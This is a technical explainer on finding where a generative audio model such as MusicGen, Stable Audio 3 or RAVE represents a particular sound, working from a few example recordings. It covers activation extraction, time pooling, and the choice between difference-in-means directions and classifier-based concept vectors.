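# Locating user-specified concepts in a generative audio model from a few example recordings

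## What does it mean to find a sound inside a generative audio model?

A generative audio model is a neural network that produces new sound, such as a whole song, a single note or a slamming door. To do this, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent, and finding a sound inside the model means identifying which activations go with that sound. Most researchers who do this start from a word ("piano", "reggae") or a large labelled collection. A few recordings can also serve as the starting point, which suits a person who knows a sound by ear. Few published studies have done exactly that, so much of the relevant evidence comes from labelled datasets, text prompts, and networks that classify audio or images rather than generate sound.

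Suppose a musician has five recordings of one frame drum, a shallow hand drum with a single skin, and wants to find what in a given model responds to that particular drum. The musician can describe it as a "frame drum", and perhaps as "dry" or "a bit papery", but those words fit thousands of other drums. The five recordings, called the concept clips, can identify it more specifically, but to learn anything from them the musician also needs a comparison set of recordings without the drum.

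### Three families of model

What it means to find a sound in a model depends on how the model generates audio. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) sorts most current music generators into two families, one that predicts discrete audio tokens and one that removes noise from a compressed version of the audio. It treats real-time autoencoders, which musicians play like instruments, as a separate family.

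*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) describes MusicGen, a model from Meta that generates audio by predicting tokens. A separate compression network (a codec) called EnCodec divides audio into 50 frames a second and replaces each frame with four tokens, each chosen from a list of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later token corrects the remaining error. A transformer, which is a stack of similar layers that pass information between moments in time, predicts the tokens step by step from the earlier ones, usually guided by a text description. EnCodec then turns the tokens back into sound.

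Stable Audio 3 works on continuous numbers and on the whole clip at once. In the system that Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Audio 3*, built, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) squeezes stereo audio into about 10.8 vectors a second, each with 256 entries. These vectors are the latents. During training the system mixes a clean latent sequence x₀ with random noise ε,

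x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε,

where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and a transformer learns to predict ε − x₀, the way from the clean audio to the noise. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and follows that prediction backwards over a number of passes. This is flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

*ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) belongs to the same family but adds a language model, which first writes a plan (tempo, key, structure, coarse audio codes). A diffusion transformer of about two billion parameters then renders the plan in four to eight passes. Anyone looking for the frame drum there has two networks to search.

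RAVE is much smaller and takes no text. Its encoder compresses incoming sound into a 128-dimensional latent, and its decoder rebuilds a waveform from that latent about 20 times faster than real time on a laptop processor (Caillon and Esling, 2021, *RAVE*). A RAVE model usually covers a narrow range of sounds. For example, McCallum and Grierson (2026, *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*) trained one model on strings, one on drums and one on a single pop singer's voice.

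### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A layer is one stage of processing. Each layer in MusicGen contains self-attention, which brings in information from earlier moments; cross-attention, which brings in the text; and a feed-forward block, which processes each moment by itself. All three read from a running vector, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. Each 20-millisecond step has its own vector, with 1,024 entries in the small MusicGen and 2,048 in the large one, according to *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025).

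The feed-forward block expands the vector to four times its width, sets negative values to zero and compresses it again. A neuron usually means one unit of the expanded vector. The large model has 8,192 neurons per layer. The MusicGen decoder in *EXPOTION* (2025) has 48 layers, and at that depth the total is just under 400,000 neurons.

Stable Audio 3 has the same structure, with 20, 24 or 26 layers depending on the version, and Evans and colleagues use the term "residual stream" themselves. Two things complicate the search. Each vector covers about 93 milliseconds, so the attack of a drum stroke can fall within a single frame. The network also recomputes every vector on each denoising pass, and the noise level adjusts each layer's behaviour, so identifying an activation requires specifying the pass as well as the layer and the moment. In addition, the model has 64 "memory" vectors that every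 moment can draw on but that don't correspond to any moment in the clip.

RAVE's decoder is a chain of convolutions, which are banks of filters that slide along the signal. McCallum and Grierson treat each of the 28 convolutions as a layer and each filter's output channel as a neuron. The decoder has no equivalent of a transformer's residual stream. The shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer span only one block, and the time resolution changes at every upsampling stage, so a vector from one part of the decoder can't be compared directly with one from another.

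McCallum and Grierson are cautious about applying the idea of neurons to the other model families. Diffusion models add denoising steps, and token models, they argue, operate on discrete codebook entries, which changes what it means for a neuron to encode something. The second concern seems overstated for finding a sound inside a model. MusicGen's tokens are discrete at the transformer's input and output, but the representations in between are continuous, and that is where one would look for the sound.

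### What there is to find

One possibility is that a sound corresponds to a direction in the model's residual stream. If h is the residual-stream vector at some moment and v is a fixed vector with the same number of dimensions, the dot product v · h is a single number that is large when h points the same way as v. A frame-drum direction would be a v for which that number is reliably higher when the drum is sounding than when it isn't.

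A second candidate is one neuron, or a small set of them, whose activation rises when the drum is present. The last candidate is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Singh and colleagues trained such dictionaries on MusicGen's activations for roughly 160,000 music clips, and one entry responded to taiko and other low-pitched drums.

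Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers tend to assume which of these is the right thing to look for, usually favouring whatever their method returns, when they should treat the answer as a hypothesis. In RAVE, 73 percent of neurons tracked at least three of the four properties that McCallum and Grierson measured on real recordings (pitch, tempo, and two aspects of the spectrum), so a neuron that responds only to frame drums seems unlikely there. Such specialised neurons are still possible in other networks. Hu and colleagues cite work on image networks that found single units with a recognisable meaning, and changing those units changed what the network did.

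Representing a concept as a direction also assumes that the concept varies along a straight line. This held almost perfectly for pure tones in RAVE, where a linear readout of a layer recovered 99 percent of the variation in pitch. For real recordings, a linear readout recovered only 27 percent and a nonlinear one 38 percent (McCallum and Grierson). The musician's clips are real recordings, so a single direction will probably capture only part of what the model represents about the drum.

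### Responding, decoding and causing

Suppose the search turns something up. There are three different claims one might make about it, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest sense of finding a sound is that an activation responds to it, with a higher value on the concept clips than on the comparison set. This is easy to show, but it is also easy to read too much into it. When McCallum and Grierson played drum recordings into a RAVE model they had trained only on strings, 87 percent of its neurons tracked the brightness of the drums more closely than a chance threshold. That doesn't show that the model can generate drums. In MusicGen, the activations at each moment serve to predict the next tokens, so a neuron whose activation rises during the drum clips may reflect either the stroke that has just sounded or the one that the rhythm makes likely next.

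The next claim is that the sound can be decoded, which means that a probe, a small model trained on the activations, can predict from them whether the drum is present. Decoding uses the information in a whole group of activations, so it can succeed even when no single activation responds strongly. In RAVE, the middle layers were best for decoding all four properties jointly, but for three of the four, individual neurons correlated most strongly with the property near the two ends of the decoder.

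Most people care about whether the activation causes the sound in the output. To test this, someone has to change the activation during generation and listen to the result. One way is steering, which pushes activations along a direction to strengthen or weaken the concept. Another is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a version of patching to find the layers of an audio diffusion model that control a musical concept. One layer receives a prompt that names the concept, while every other layer receives a different prompt. If the concept still appears in the audio, that layer counts as functional for it.

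At least in image models, the places where a probe can decode a concept can be very different from the places that affect the model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in simple pictures. In its final layers, probes could decode the total count from the object positions with over 90 percent accuracy, yet patching those positions left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes could decode little from the same positions, but patching them flipped the answer. A researcher who relied on probes to find what determines the answer would have chosen the final-layer positions and overlooked the middle-layer ones.

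*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related split in a language model between features that only a probe used and features that also mattered to the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both flipped the model's answers far more often than removing an equal number that only the probe used.

Neither result comes from audio, but the closest audio evidence is consistent with both. Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen using features that were shown to respond to particular kinds of music. Only 15 to 35 percent of these features, depending on the setup, moved the output closer to the clips they responded to. A feature's strong response to the musician's five clips is therefore a reason to run the causal test, but it does not reliably predict the result.

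A successful test can show that an activation affects a sound without showing what the activation contributes. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If weakening an activation removes the drum, the activation may carry the drum's timbre, or it may carry something the drum needs, such as a sharp onset. The rest of the network may also compensate for the change, which can make an important component look unimportant.

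### A concept given by examples

When a user types "frame drum", all the training captions that contained those words determine what they mean to the model, so the user gets a typical frame drum as the model learned it. *DreamAudio* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "dog barking", which yields barks of many breeds and moods, though a user may want one specific dog. A clip specifies an exact sound but doesn't indicate which category the user has in mind.

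Example clips can also help locate sounds that have no name. Singh and colleagues found MusicGen features for wavering bell-like timbres and for various electronic beeps, neither of which is a standard category. Another feature responded to MIDI piano in pop ballads, apparently because of the rigid timing and flattened dynamics typical of that style. A model can group sounds by how they were produced as much as by instrument, so its nearest match to the five clips might be something like "dry percussion, recorded close".

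The drawback of using examples is that they are ambiguous. The five clips share a drum, but probably also a player, a room, a microphone and a tuning. Even if the drum were all they shared, they would be equally good examples of percussion, hand drums, frame drums, this frame drum, and this frame drum struck near the rim. The clips alone don't show which of these the musician means.

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, ran into this with far more data than five clips. They used two separate collections of labelled sounds to look for class-specific neurons in an audio encoder, a network that represents sound but doesn't generate it. The "train" neurons from one collection overlapped more with neurons for wind, an acoustically different class, than with the "train" neurons from the other collection, probably because recordings of trains tend to have wind in the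 background.

Properties like these, which the clips share by accident, are confounds. How specific the target should be, from percussion in general down to one stroke on one drum, is instead the musician's choice. The musician makes it by selecting recordings to compare with the five clips. Comparing them with piano recordings picks out something like percussion, while comparing them with other frame drums in the same room picks out this drum. The musician doesn't need a word for the property, only recordings that lack it.

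### Reproducing a sound without locating it

Customisation, a neighbouring line of research, also starts with a few reference recordings, but it aims to make the model produce the reference sound rather than find it inside the model. In DreamAudio, for example, a user supplies clips with short captions, additional encoder blocks extract features from them, and the generator blends those features into new audio that follows a text prompt. Yuan and colleagues trained the system so that it needs no further training for a new sound. On 25 invented scenes with sounds such as laser guns and monster roars, ten listeners rated the best-scoring version 4.17 out of 5 for how well it presented the reference sounds, compared with 3.26 for an earlier retrieval-based system.

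Other methods adjust the model itself. ACE-Step 1.5 lets users train a LoRA, a small set of added weights, on a few songs. *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings* (2026) further trains Stable Audio 3 on recordings of the guqin, a Chinese zither, mostly by having it continue a given passage.

If the musician only wants more of the frame drum, customisation is probably the better tool, but it reveals very little about where the model represents the drum. DreamAudio feeds the reference features into every block of its decoder, so no single block can be identified as the drum's location. Success also doesn't show that the original model had any representation of the drum, since the added encoder or weights may have supplied it. Searching a model's existing activations, by contrast, can only find what the model learned in training. If those activations are the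 same for this drum as for every other dry hand drum, no choice of clips will separate this drum from the others.

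## How do you get activations for a recording the model did not make?

The musician's five clips came from a microphone, so there are no activations for them yet. To get them, the musician converts each clip into the network's input format, runs the network on it and saves the activations, which are the numbers the network computes along the way, ignoring the output. The steps depend on the model family, and so does the risk that the saved activations differ from those the network would compute while generating a frame drum sound itself.

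### Token models

For MusicGen, the musician resamples the clip to 32 kHz, mixes it down to mono and passes it through EnCodec to get its tokens. Because the tokens are already known, the transformer doesn't have to predict them step by step, and a single pass over the whole sequence yields the activations at every layer and frame. This is called teacher forcing, after the training procedure that works the same way.

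Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, using four-second synthetic clips of notes, chords and rhythms. Each clip became 200 frames, so the 48 layers of the large MusicGen model gave 48 × 200 × 2,048 numbers, almost 20 million per clip. Before MusicGen, *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval* (2021) took activations from the middle layer of Jukebox, an earlier token model. It reduced each 24-second clip to 4,800 numbers and used them to predict properties such as genre and key.

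Copet and colleagues stagger MusicGen's four tokens per frame by one step each, so the last correction for a frame enters the transformer 60 milliseconds after the first rough version. If this drum's distinguishing feature is its papery finish rather than its thump, the relevant activations may lag slightly behind the stroke.

### Autoencoders

With RAVE, the musician encodes the clip, then decodes it and records the decoder's activations as it runs. McCallum and Grierson attached a hook, a small function that copies a layer's output, to each convolution. They took the values after the nonlinearity but before the decoder adds back the signal that bypasses the layer, so each measurement reflects only that layer's contribution. The same procedure worked on 13 layers of the EnCodec decoder.

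A variational encoder like RAVE's gives a mean and a spread for each latent entry. Decoding the mean, rather than a random sample, makes the result repeatable.

### Diffusion and flow models: adding noise

In the simplest method for Stable Audio 3, the musician encodes the clip to a latent, mixes in random noise at a chosen level t, and runs the transformer once on the result. The transformer was trained on this kind of mixture, so the input is not unusual for it.

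The choice of t determines how much of the clip remains in the mixture. Its weight is 80 percent at t = 0.2 and only 10 percent at t = 0.9. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) suggests that pitch information can survive some noise. A small probe detected the twelve pitch classes from the latents of Stable Audio Open, an earlier model. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.663 on clean latents and 0.579 after noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added. The loss is mild, but the probe used the latents and not the denoising network's activations, and a short percussive attack may not survive noise as well as a sustained pitch.

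Image and video models provide more evidence on which noise level to use. Their timesteps conventionally run from 0 (clean) to about 1,000. In *From Image to Video* (2025), a little noise (step 200) gave the best features for most tasks, and a lot of noise made them worse. *Revelio* (2024) found that the best level depended on how fine the categories were. The lowest levels worked best for pet breeds and aircraft types, while about step 200 worked best for broad object classes. If audio behaves the same way, finding a particular frame drum should need less noise than finding percussion in general. *CleanDIFT* (2024) extracts features without adding noise, so there is no level to choose, and its features were better for labelling image regions than those from the best noise level.

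None of this establishes the right noise level for audio, so it seems sensible to try a few, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and keep the results separate. The random noise also adds variation. Averaging over several draws reduces it, and using the same draws for the concept clips and the comparison set cancels part of what remains. Five clips at three levels with eight draws each take 120 passes, which is still little compute.

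### Running the sampler backwards

The alternative is inversion, which starts from the recording and follows the model's own predictions towards noise. In the notation used for Stable Audio 3, each step is

x_{t+Δ} = x_t + Δ · v(x_t, t, c),

where v is the network's prediction, Δ is the step size and c is the text condition. The musician saves the activations at every step. Unlike separately noised copies, these belong to one continuous path, and running the sampler forwards from its end should roughly regenerate the clip.

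The reconstruction is only approximate because inversion and generation evaluate the network at different points. Generating back from t + Δ to t uses the prediction at the noisier point, whereas inversion uses the prediction at the cleaner one. The two steps cancel only if the prediction stays constant between those points, and the differences add up along the path. *MEDIC* (2024) describes the same problem for DDIM inversion, the counterpart for older diffusion models. DDIM inversion assumes infinitely small steps, an assumption that most text-conditioned models don't satisfy in practice.

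Most work on audio inversion aims at editing. In *FlowSonic*, Boudaghi and Zare (2026) invert a real recording together with a text prompt describing it, store the cross-attention activations, and reuse them while generating an edited version. They use simple steps like the one above for inversion and a more accurate numerical method for generation, where errors do more damage. *Abstract Sound Fusion with Unconditional Inversion Models* (2025) derives inversions for the sampler that Stable Audio Open uses. According to *MusRec* (2025), inversion for rectified flow, the straight-path form of flow matching, is still at an early stage. Inversion is harder for models that generate in few passes because each step covers more of the path. With eight equal steps, for example, each would cover an eighth of it.

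*Zero-Shot Unsupervised and Text-Based Audio Editing Using DDPM Inversion* (2024) instead extracts a series of noise vectors that make a random sampler reproduce the recording. These vectors encode the recording's structure more strongly than ordinary sampling noise does, which helps editing. But they are also distributed differently from ordinary noise, which is a drawback for someone who wants activations typical of normal generation.

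Adding noise is probably the better default for locating a sound. Inversion is worth the extra work when the musician wants to regenerate the same clip with one activation changed, because that requires a denoising path that reproduces the clip.

### Text, codec, length and loudness

Most of these models expect a text caption, and a field recording has none. Singh and colleagues left the text empty, partly because they wanted to see how the model itself organises music and partly because available captions are sparse, noisy and inconsistent. Wei and colleagues also left it empty. If the concept clips are captioned "frame drum" and the comparison clips "piano", the activations will differ because of the words alone, and the search may pick up that difference instead of the difference in sound. *FreeSonic* (2026) notes that a different prompt shifts the entire inversion path, so the effect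 builds up over the steps. The musician should therefore use the same text, or none, for every clip.

When the prompt is empty, the residual stream is a better place to record than the output of the cross-attention blocks. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* uses the cross-attention output, but it builds its directions from prompts. That output is a weighted mix of vectors computed from the text, and the audio only sets the weights. An empty prompt leaves almost nothing to mix, so the output can contain very little information about the clip.

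The transformer only receives what the codec preserves. A 32 kHz sampling rate removes everything above 16 kHz, and MusicGen's four tokens per frame discard more. The musician can encode and decode each clip, then listen to check whether the papery quality is still there. If it isn't, searching the transformer won't find it.

The codec is smaller than the transformer and could be searched instead, but its activations scored lower when Wei and colleagues probed both for seven music-theory concepts. The average score was 0.701 for the codec's activations and 0.929 for the best layers of the large transformer. The gap was small for tempo (0.947 against 0.965) and large for chord progressions (0.330 against 0.901). They attribute the codec's lower scores to its training, which rewards the reconstruction of fine local detail. A drum's timbre is a local detail, so the codec might score higher on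 it than its average here.

In MusicGen, each frame can depend only on earlier frames, so silence added before the drum changes the drum's activations, but silence added after it doesn't. In a diffusion transformer like Stable Audio 3's, every frame can depend on every other, so padding at either end can change all the activations. If the five drum clips are short and padded but the comparison clips aren't, the search may find silence instead of the drum. It's safer to cut all clips to the same length, with the sound at about the same point in each.

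**Loudness.** McCallum and Grierson cite an analysis of a music-tagging network whose output changed when only the input level changed. A generator may be just as sensitive, so the clips need matched levels. Matching the level of the strokes is better than matching the average level of whole clips, which would turn up a lone stroke in a mostly silent clip.

### Pooling over time

The musician now has a value for every activation at every frame and usually wants one value per clip. At 50 frames a second, a ten-second clip has 500 frames, and a drum hit of 0.2 seconds fills 10 of them. If the hit raises an activation in those frames, the mean over the clip rises by only a fiftieth as much. Stable Audio 3 has the same problem, with about 108 frames in ten seconds, two or three of which contain the hit.

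Averaging dilutes the drum's effect, but it also reduces noise. Suppose an activation fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1, independently in each frame, and the drum raises it by 3 for those 10 frames. The table below gives the approximate pooled values. Its last column divides the gap between the two clips by the typical random spread of the pooled value.

| Pooling | Clip without drum | Clip with one hit | Gap relative to spread |
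|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 frames | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 4.5 | about 3 |
| Mean of the highest 2 percent | 2.4 | 3.3 | about 4 |
| Mean of the 10 frames with the hit | 0.0 | 3.0 | 9.5 |

The mean does worst, though it trails the event window by a factor of about seven (the square root of 50) rather than 50. The gap is larger in real recordings because the room, the key and the other instruments affect all the frames of a clip together, so averaging over time doesn't remove their effects. If all the noise were like this, the mean would trail by a factor of 50.

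The maximum keeps the hit at full strength but also picks up any stray peak, such as a cough, a codec glitch or the abrupt start of the clip. It also grows with clip length. In this example, the expected maximum without a drum is 2.7 for a four-second clip and 3.0 for a ten-second one. Finding a direction this way means taking the maximum of each of the 2,048 residual-stream entries separately, which combines values from different moments into a vector that never occurred in the network. The maximum therefore suits single neurons and SAE features better than whole vectors.

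Averaging the highest few percent of frames is a compromise that keeps one stray frame from determining the result. It works best when that percentage roughly matches the share of the recording the sound takes up. If a hit lasts 10 frames in a 500-frame recording, averaging the highest 10 percent would include 40 frames from outside the hit.

An event window requires someone to mark where the drum sounds, which takes minutes for five clips. Most of its noise comes from inaccurate marking. A window that starts late, for example, misses the attack. In MusicGen, the window should also extend slightly past the stroke because the tokens are staggered. The comparison clips need windows too. If the drum windows all start on an attack and the comparison windows start at arbitrary points, the resulting detector may respond to attacks in general.

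Published work mostly uses the mean across frames. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) compared it with using only the last frame, a practice borrowed from language models, on Wei and colleagues' synthetic clips. The mean scored 0.942 on average, and the last frame scored 0.776. For scales, the scores were 0.956 and 0.546. These clips are the best case for a mean because the concept fills the whole recording, unlike a single drum stroke.

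*SMITIN* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) did use the last frame of three-second segments, with separate probes for each of MusicGen's attention heads (the parallel units within self-attention). Passages where the target instrument was silent had already been removed, so it was usually still playing at the end of a segment. The probe results also suggest that an event window makes sense. On one recording in which the drums stopped at 3.5 seconds, the drum probes' values were close to 1 until then and dropped afterwards.

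Singh and colleagues averaged each SAE feature's activation over a track and separately counted the feature as present if it was active at any moment. The count includes features that respond to a single stroke, which the average ranks below features for sustained sounds.

### Do recordings and generated sounds produce the same activations?

When a token model processes the tokens EnCodec returned for a clip, its activations are the same, apart from rounding, as if it had generated those tokens itself with the same text, because each frame depends only on earlier tokens. In text-guided generation, MusicGen normally runs twice at each step, once with the text and once without, and combines the predictions. Activations with empty text are therefore a normal part of generation, but they leave out the pass that uses the prompt.

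MusicGen's own output isn't quite like recorded music. Koo and colleagues trained probes to tell the two apart from MusicGen's activations. The probe on the best attention head was right 96.2 percent of the time, and the average across heads was 77.5 percent. This makes it risky to contrast five recorded drum clips with a comparison set that the model generated, because the strongest difference between the sets might just be that only one of them is recorded.

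There is also evidence that what probes learn from recordings applies to audio the model generates. Koo and colleagues trained probes on recordings, applied them to audio that MusicGen was generating, and compared the results with listeners' judgements of whether an instrument was present. The correlation averaged 0.58, ranging from 0.45 for piano to 0.78 for drums. Four separate instrument recognisers scored between 0.57 and 0.65 on the same clips, so much of the disagreement with listeners probably comes from the difficulty of the task. Some of the clips came from runs steered with these same probes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues also learned directions from audio fed into the model, and these directions changed which notes it generated.

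For diffusion models, the match is less certain because a noised recording contains a trace of a real drum at every noise level, while a latent halfway through generation contains only what the model has produced so far, including its mistakes. The two could differ a lot at high noise levels, where the model relies mostly on the text. RAVE's decoder computes the same thing for a given latent regardless of its source, but a performer who moves the latent controls by hand can reach combinations that no recording would produce.

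The musician can measure part of the effect of extraction directly by having the model generate a dozen clips with a frame drum in them and saving the activations. The musician then encodes the finished audio as if it were a recording and extracts the activations again. Since the sound is the same, any difference between the two sets comes from the extraction. A candidate activation found on the five real clips should rise at the drum strokes in both sets. If it rises only in the second set, it may be useful for recognising the drum but is a poor candidate for controlling it.

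## How do a few clips become a direction?

After extraction and pooling, each of the five drum clips and each recording in the comparison set is a single vector, with 2,048 entries in the large MusicGen model. Two standard methods turn these vectors into a direction v that tracks the drum. The first subtracts the average of the comparison set from the average of the concept clips. The second trains a classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights as v. The two methods can produce very different directions from the same clips.

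### Subtracting the averages

If μ₊ is the average vector of the concept clips and μ₋ that of the comparison set, the difference in means is

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Researchers usually divide v by its length and choose a strength separately when they use it for steering.

The formula follows from a simple model of what a sound does to the activations. Suppose that each clip's vector is

h = b + t a + ε,

where b is a baseline common to all clips, t is 1 if the drum is present and 0 if it isn't, a is what the drum adds, and ε is everything else about the clip. The concept clips average b + a plus their average ε, and the comparison clips average b plus theirs. Subtracting removes b and leaves a, as long as ε has the same average in both sets.

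This method makes two assumptions. The first is that the drum shifts every clip's activations by the same vector. That can't be quite true, since a hard stroke presumably shifts them more than a soft one, but v is then an average shift, which is still useful. The second is that the two sets differ on average only in the drum. If the five drum clips share a room and the comparison clips were recorded elsewhere, v also includes the room's effect, and more arithmetic won't remove it.

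The formula also shows how the comparison set affects the direction. Suppose the musician computes one direction against piano recordings and another against other frame drums. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the drum's own average and leaves the average of the other frame drums minus the average of the pianos. The result is a direction for frame drums in general, which doesn't depend on the five clips.

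Most published directions of this kind for music models come from text or from far more than a few examples. *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation* (2025) uses sets of prompts for contrasts such as fast and slow or bright and dark. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) works with a model that generates notes instead of audio, and uses 1,280 musical passages on each side of a contrast to find directions for properties such as pitch and note length.

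*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* uses pairs of prompts, one that calls for the concept and one that suppresses it, and averages the within-pair differences across all pairs. Whatever the two members of a pair have in common cancels exactly, though the formula is the same as without pairing. A musician with a clean recording of the drum could make audio pairs by mixing it into each comparison recording and keeping the original as the other half.

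Pairs also show which entries of the vector change consistently. AUSteer, another method that *TADA!* describes, measures how often each entry's difference has the same sign across pairs. With only five pairs, this is weak evidence. The difference for an entry unrelated to the drum would have the same sign in all five about one time in 16, which would give about 128 false hits among 2,048 entries.

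### Training a classifier

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) developed the classifier method for networks that classify images. A user supplies examples of a concept, such as striped textures, along with a set of random images. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations h at one layer. It computes w · h + c and labels an image "striped" if the result is positive. The vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, is called the concept activation vector, or CAV. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.

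Linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest linear classifiers, shows how a CAV relates to the difference in means. It assumes that the vectors in each set follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that the two distributions have different centres but the same covariance Σ, a table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. How much better the drum distribution explains a vector h than the other one does is then

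log [p(h | drum) / p(h | no drum)] = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant.

The terms that are quadratic in h are the same for both sets, so they cancel, and the best boundary is flat. The weights are therefore

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋).

So this classifier starts from the same difference in means but also corrects for how much each entry varies. An entry that barely varies gets a large weight even if the drum changes it only a little. Logistic regression and support vector machines, which are more common for CAVs, drop the Gaussian assumption and fit the boundary directly, but they also give more weight to steady entries than to noisy ones.

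Any of these classifiers is hard to trust when trained on only a handful of clips. With 20 comparison clips, the musician has 25 points in a 2,048-dimensional space. A flat boundary can separate so few points perfectly under almost any labelling, including a random one. Perfect accuracy on the training clips is therefore no evidence that the model represents the drum. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV.

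Infinitely many boundaries separate the 25 points, and the clips alone can't determine which is best. The covariance has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and an estimate of it from 25 clips has no inverse. In practice, a penalty on large weights selects one boundary, so the direction depends partly on a setting unrelated to the drum.

Kim and colleagues use their CAVs to test whether moving the activations along the vector raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra". Music generators don't have class scores, so that test doesn't carry over directly. A simpler check that does carry over is to sort examples by their similarity to the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. The musician could rank a few hundred other recordings by v · h and listen to the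 top ten. Ten frame drums would be encouraging, while ten dry recordings of assorted instruments would suggest that the direction has more to do with the room than with the instrument.

### Why the best detector can be a poor vector to add

Suppose the activation vector has only two entries. The drum raises the first by 2 on average and the second by 1. For unrelated reasons, the first entry varies a lot (a variance of 4) and the second very little (0.25), independently of each other and equally in both sets. The difference in means is (2, 1). The classifier divides each entry by its variance and gets (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

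(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 4) / (√5 × √16.25) ≈ 0.55.

That is an angle of about 56 degrees.

The classifier relies on the second entry, which is more useful for detecting the drum because the drum shifts it by two standard deviations and the first by only one. If half the clips contain the drum, the classifier's direction labels 87 percent of all clips correctly, compared with 73 percent for the difference in means.

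For adding the drum, the situation is reversed. The step from an average clip without the drum to an average clip with it is (2, 1). If the musician adds just enough of the classifier's direction to raise the detector's score by as much as a real drum does, the step is about (0.15, 1.23). This barely changes the first entry, where the drum makes its largest difference. If the musician instead takes a step in the same direction as long as the difference in means, the second entry overshoots its drum average by about 2.4 standard deviations, which is further than almost any drum clip reaches. The effect on the sound depends on how later layers use the two entries, so the musician still has to listen to the output.

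The penalty on large weights moves the classifier between these two extremes. One simple version adds a number λ to each variance before dividing:

| Direction | Entries | Cosine with difference in means | Clips identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, λ = 0 | (0.5, 4) | 0.55 | 87% |
| Classifier, λ = 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.80 | 81% |
| Classifier, λ = 10 | (0.14, 0.10) | 0.99 | 75% |
| Difference in means | (2, 1) | 1 | 73% |

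A heavily penalised classifier gives almost the same direction as a difference in means. Two people who compute a CAV from the same clips may therefore get quite different vectors if their software uses different default penalties.

Rescaling the activations matters too. If the musician first divides each entry by its standard deviation, the difference in means becomes (1, 2), all variances become 1, and both methods give the same direction. There are two ways to convert that direction back to the original activations, and it's easy to pick the wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviations again gives the detector (0.5, 4), and multiplying by them gives the shift (2, 1).

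Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this distinction for brain recordings before it was used in interpretability. Their paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, calls the detector a filter and the shift a pattern. In its simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Someone who assumed that large weights show where the brain signal is would wrongly conclude that the second sensor records it.

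The same can happen with the drum. If one activation responds to both the drum and the room and another only to the room, the classifier gives the second a large negative weight. Adding that direction during generation would lower the second activation, which the drum doesn't affect.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter into its pattern. Up to scale, it is

a = Σₓ w,

where Σₓ is the covariance of the data. In the two-entry example, multiplying the weights (0.5, 4) by the variances 4 and 0.25 gives (2, 1), the difference in means. They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors and a known pattern. The weights of three kinds of logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, while the converted patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. The plain covariance between each sensor and the label, which for two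 classes is proportional to the difference in means, did equally well. Training a classifier and converting it back therefore gained nothing here, at least for finding the pattern.

The conversion also works in reverse, which could help someone with few clips. Computing a detector requires the covariance, but most of the covariance describes variation unrelated to the drum, which can be estimated from any recordings. The musician could use the five clips only to estimate the average shift v, estimate the covariance Σ from a few thousand other recordings, and then compute the detector w = Σ⁻¹ v.

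In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to CAVs and proved that the pattern for a yes-or-no concept equals the difference in means. They tested the difference in means on image classifiers, using concepts they could add themselves, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions. Comparing each image's activations with and without the added concept gave them the true direction. Across three such datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's direction was, although the support vector machine separated the images better. In simple two-dimensional examples with overlapping classes, a linear classifier's direction also changed with the random seed, while the difference in means stayed close to the correct direction.

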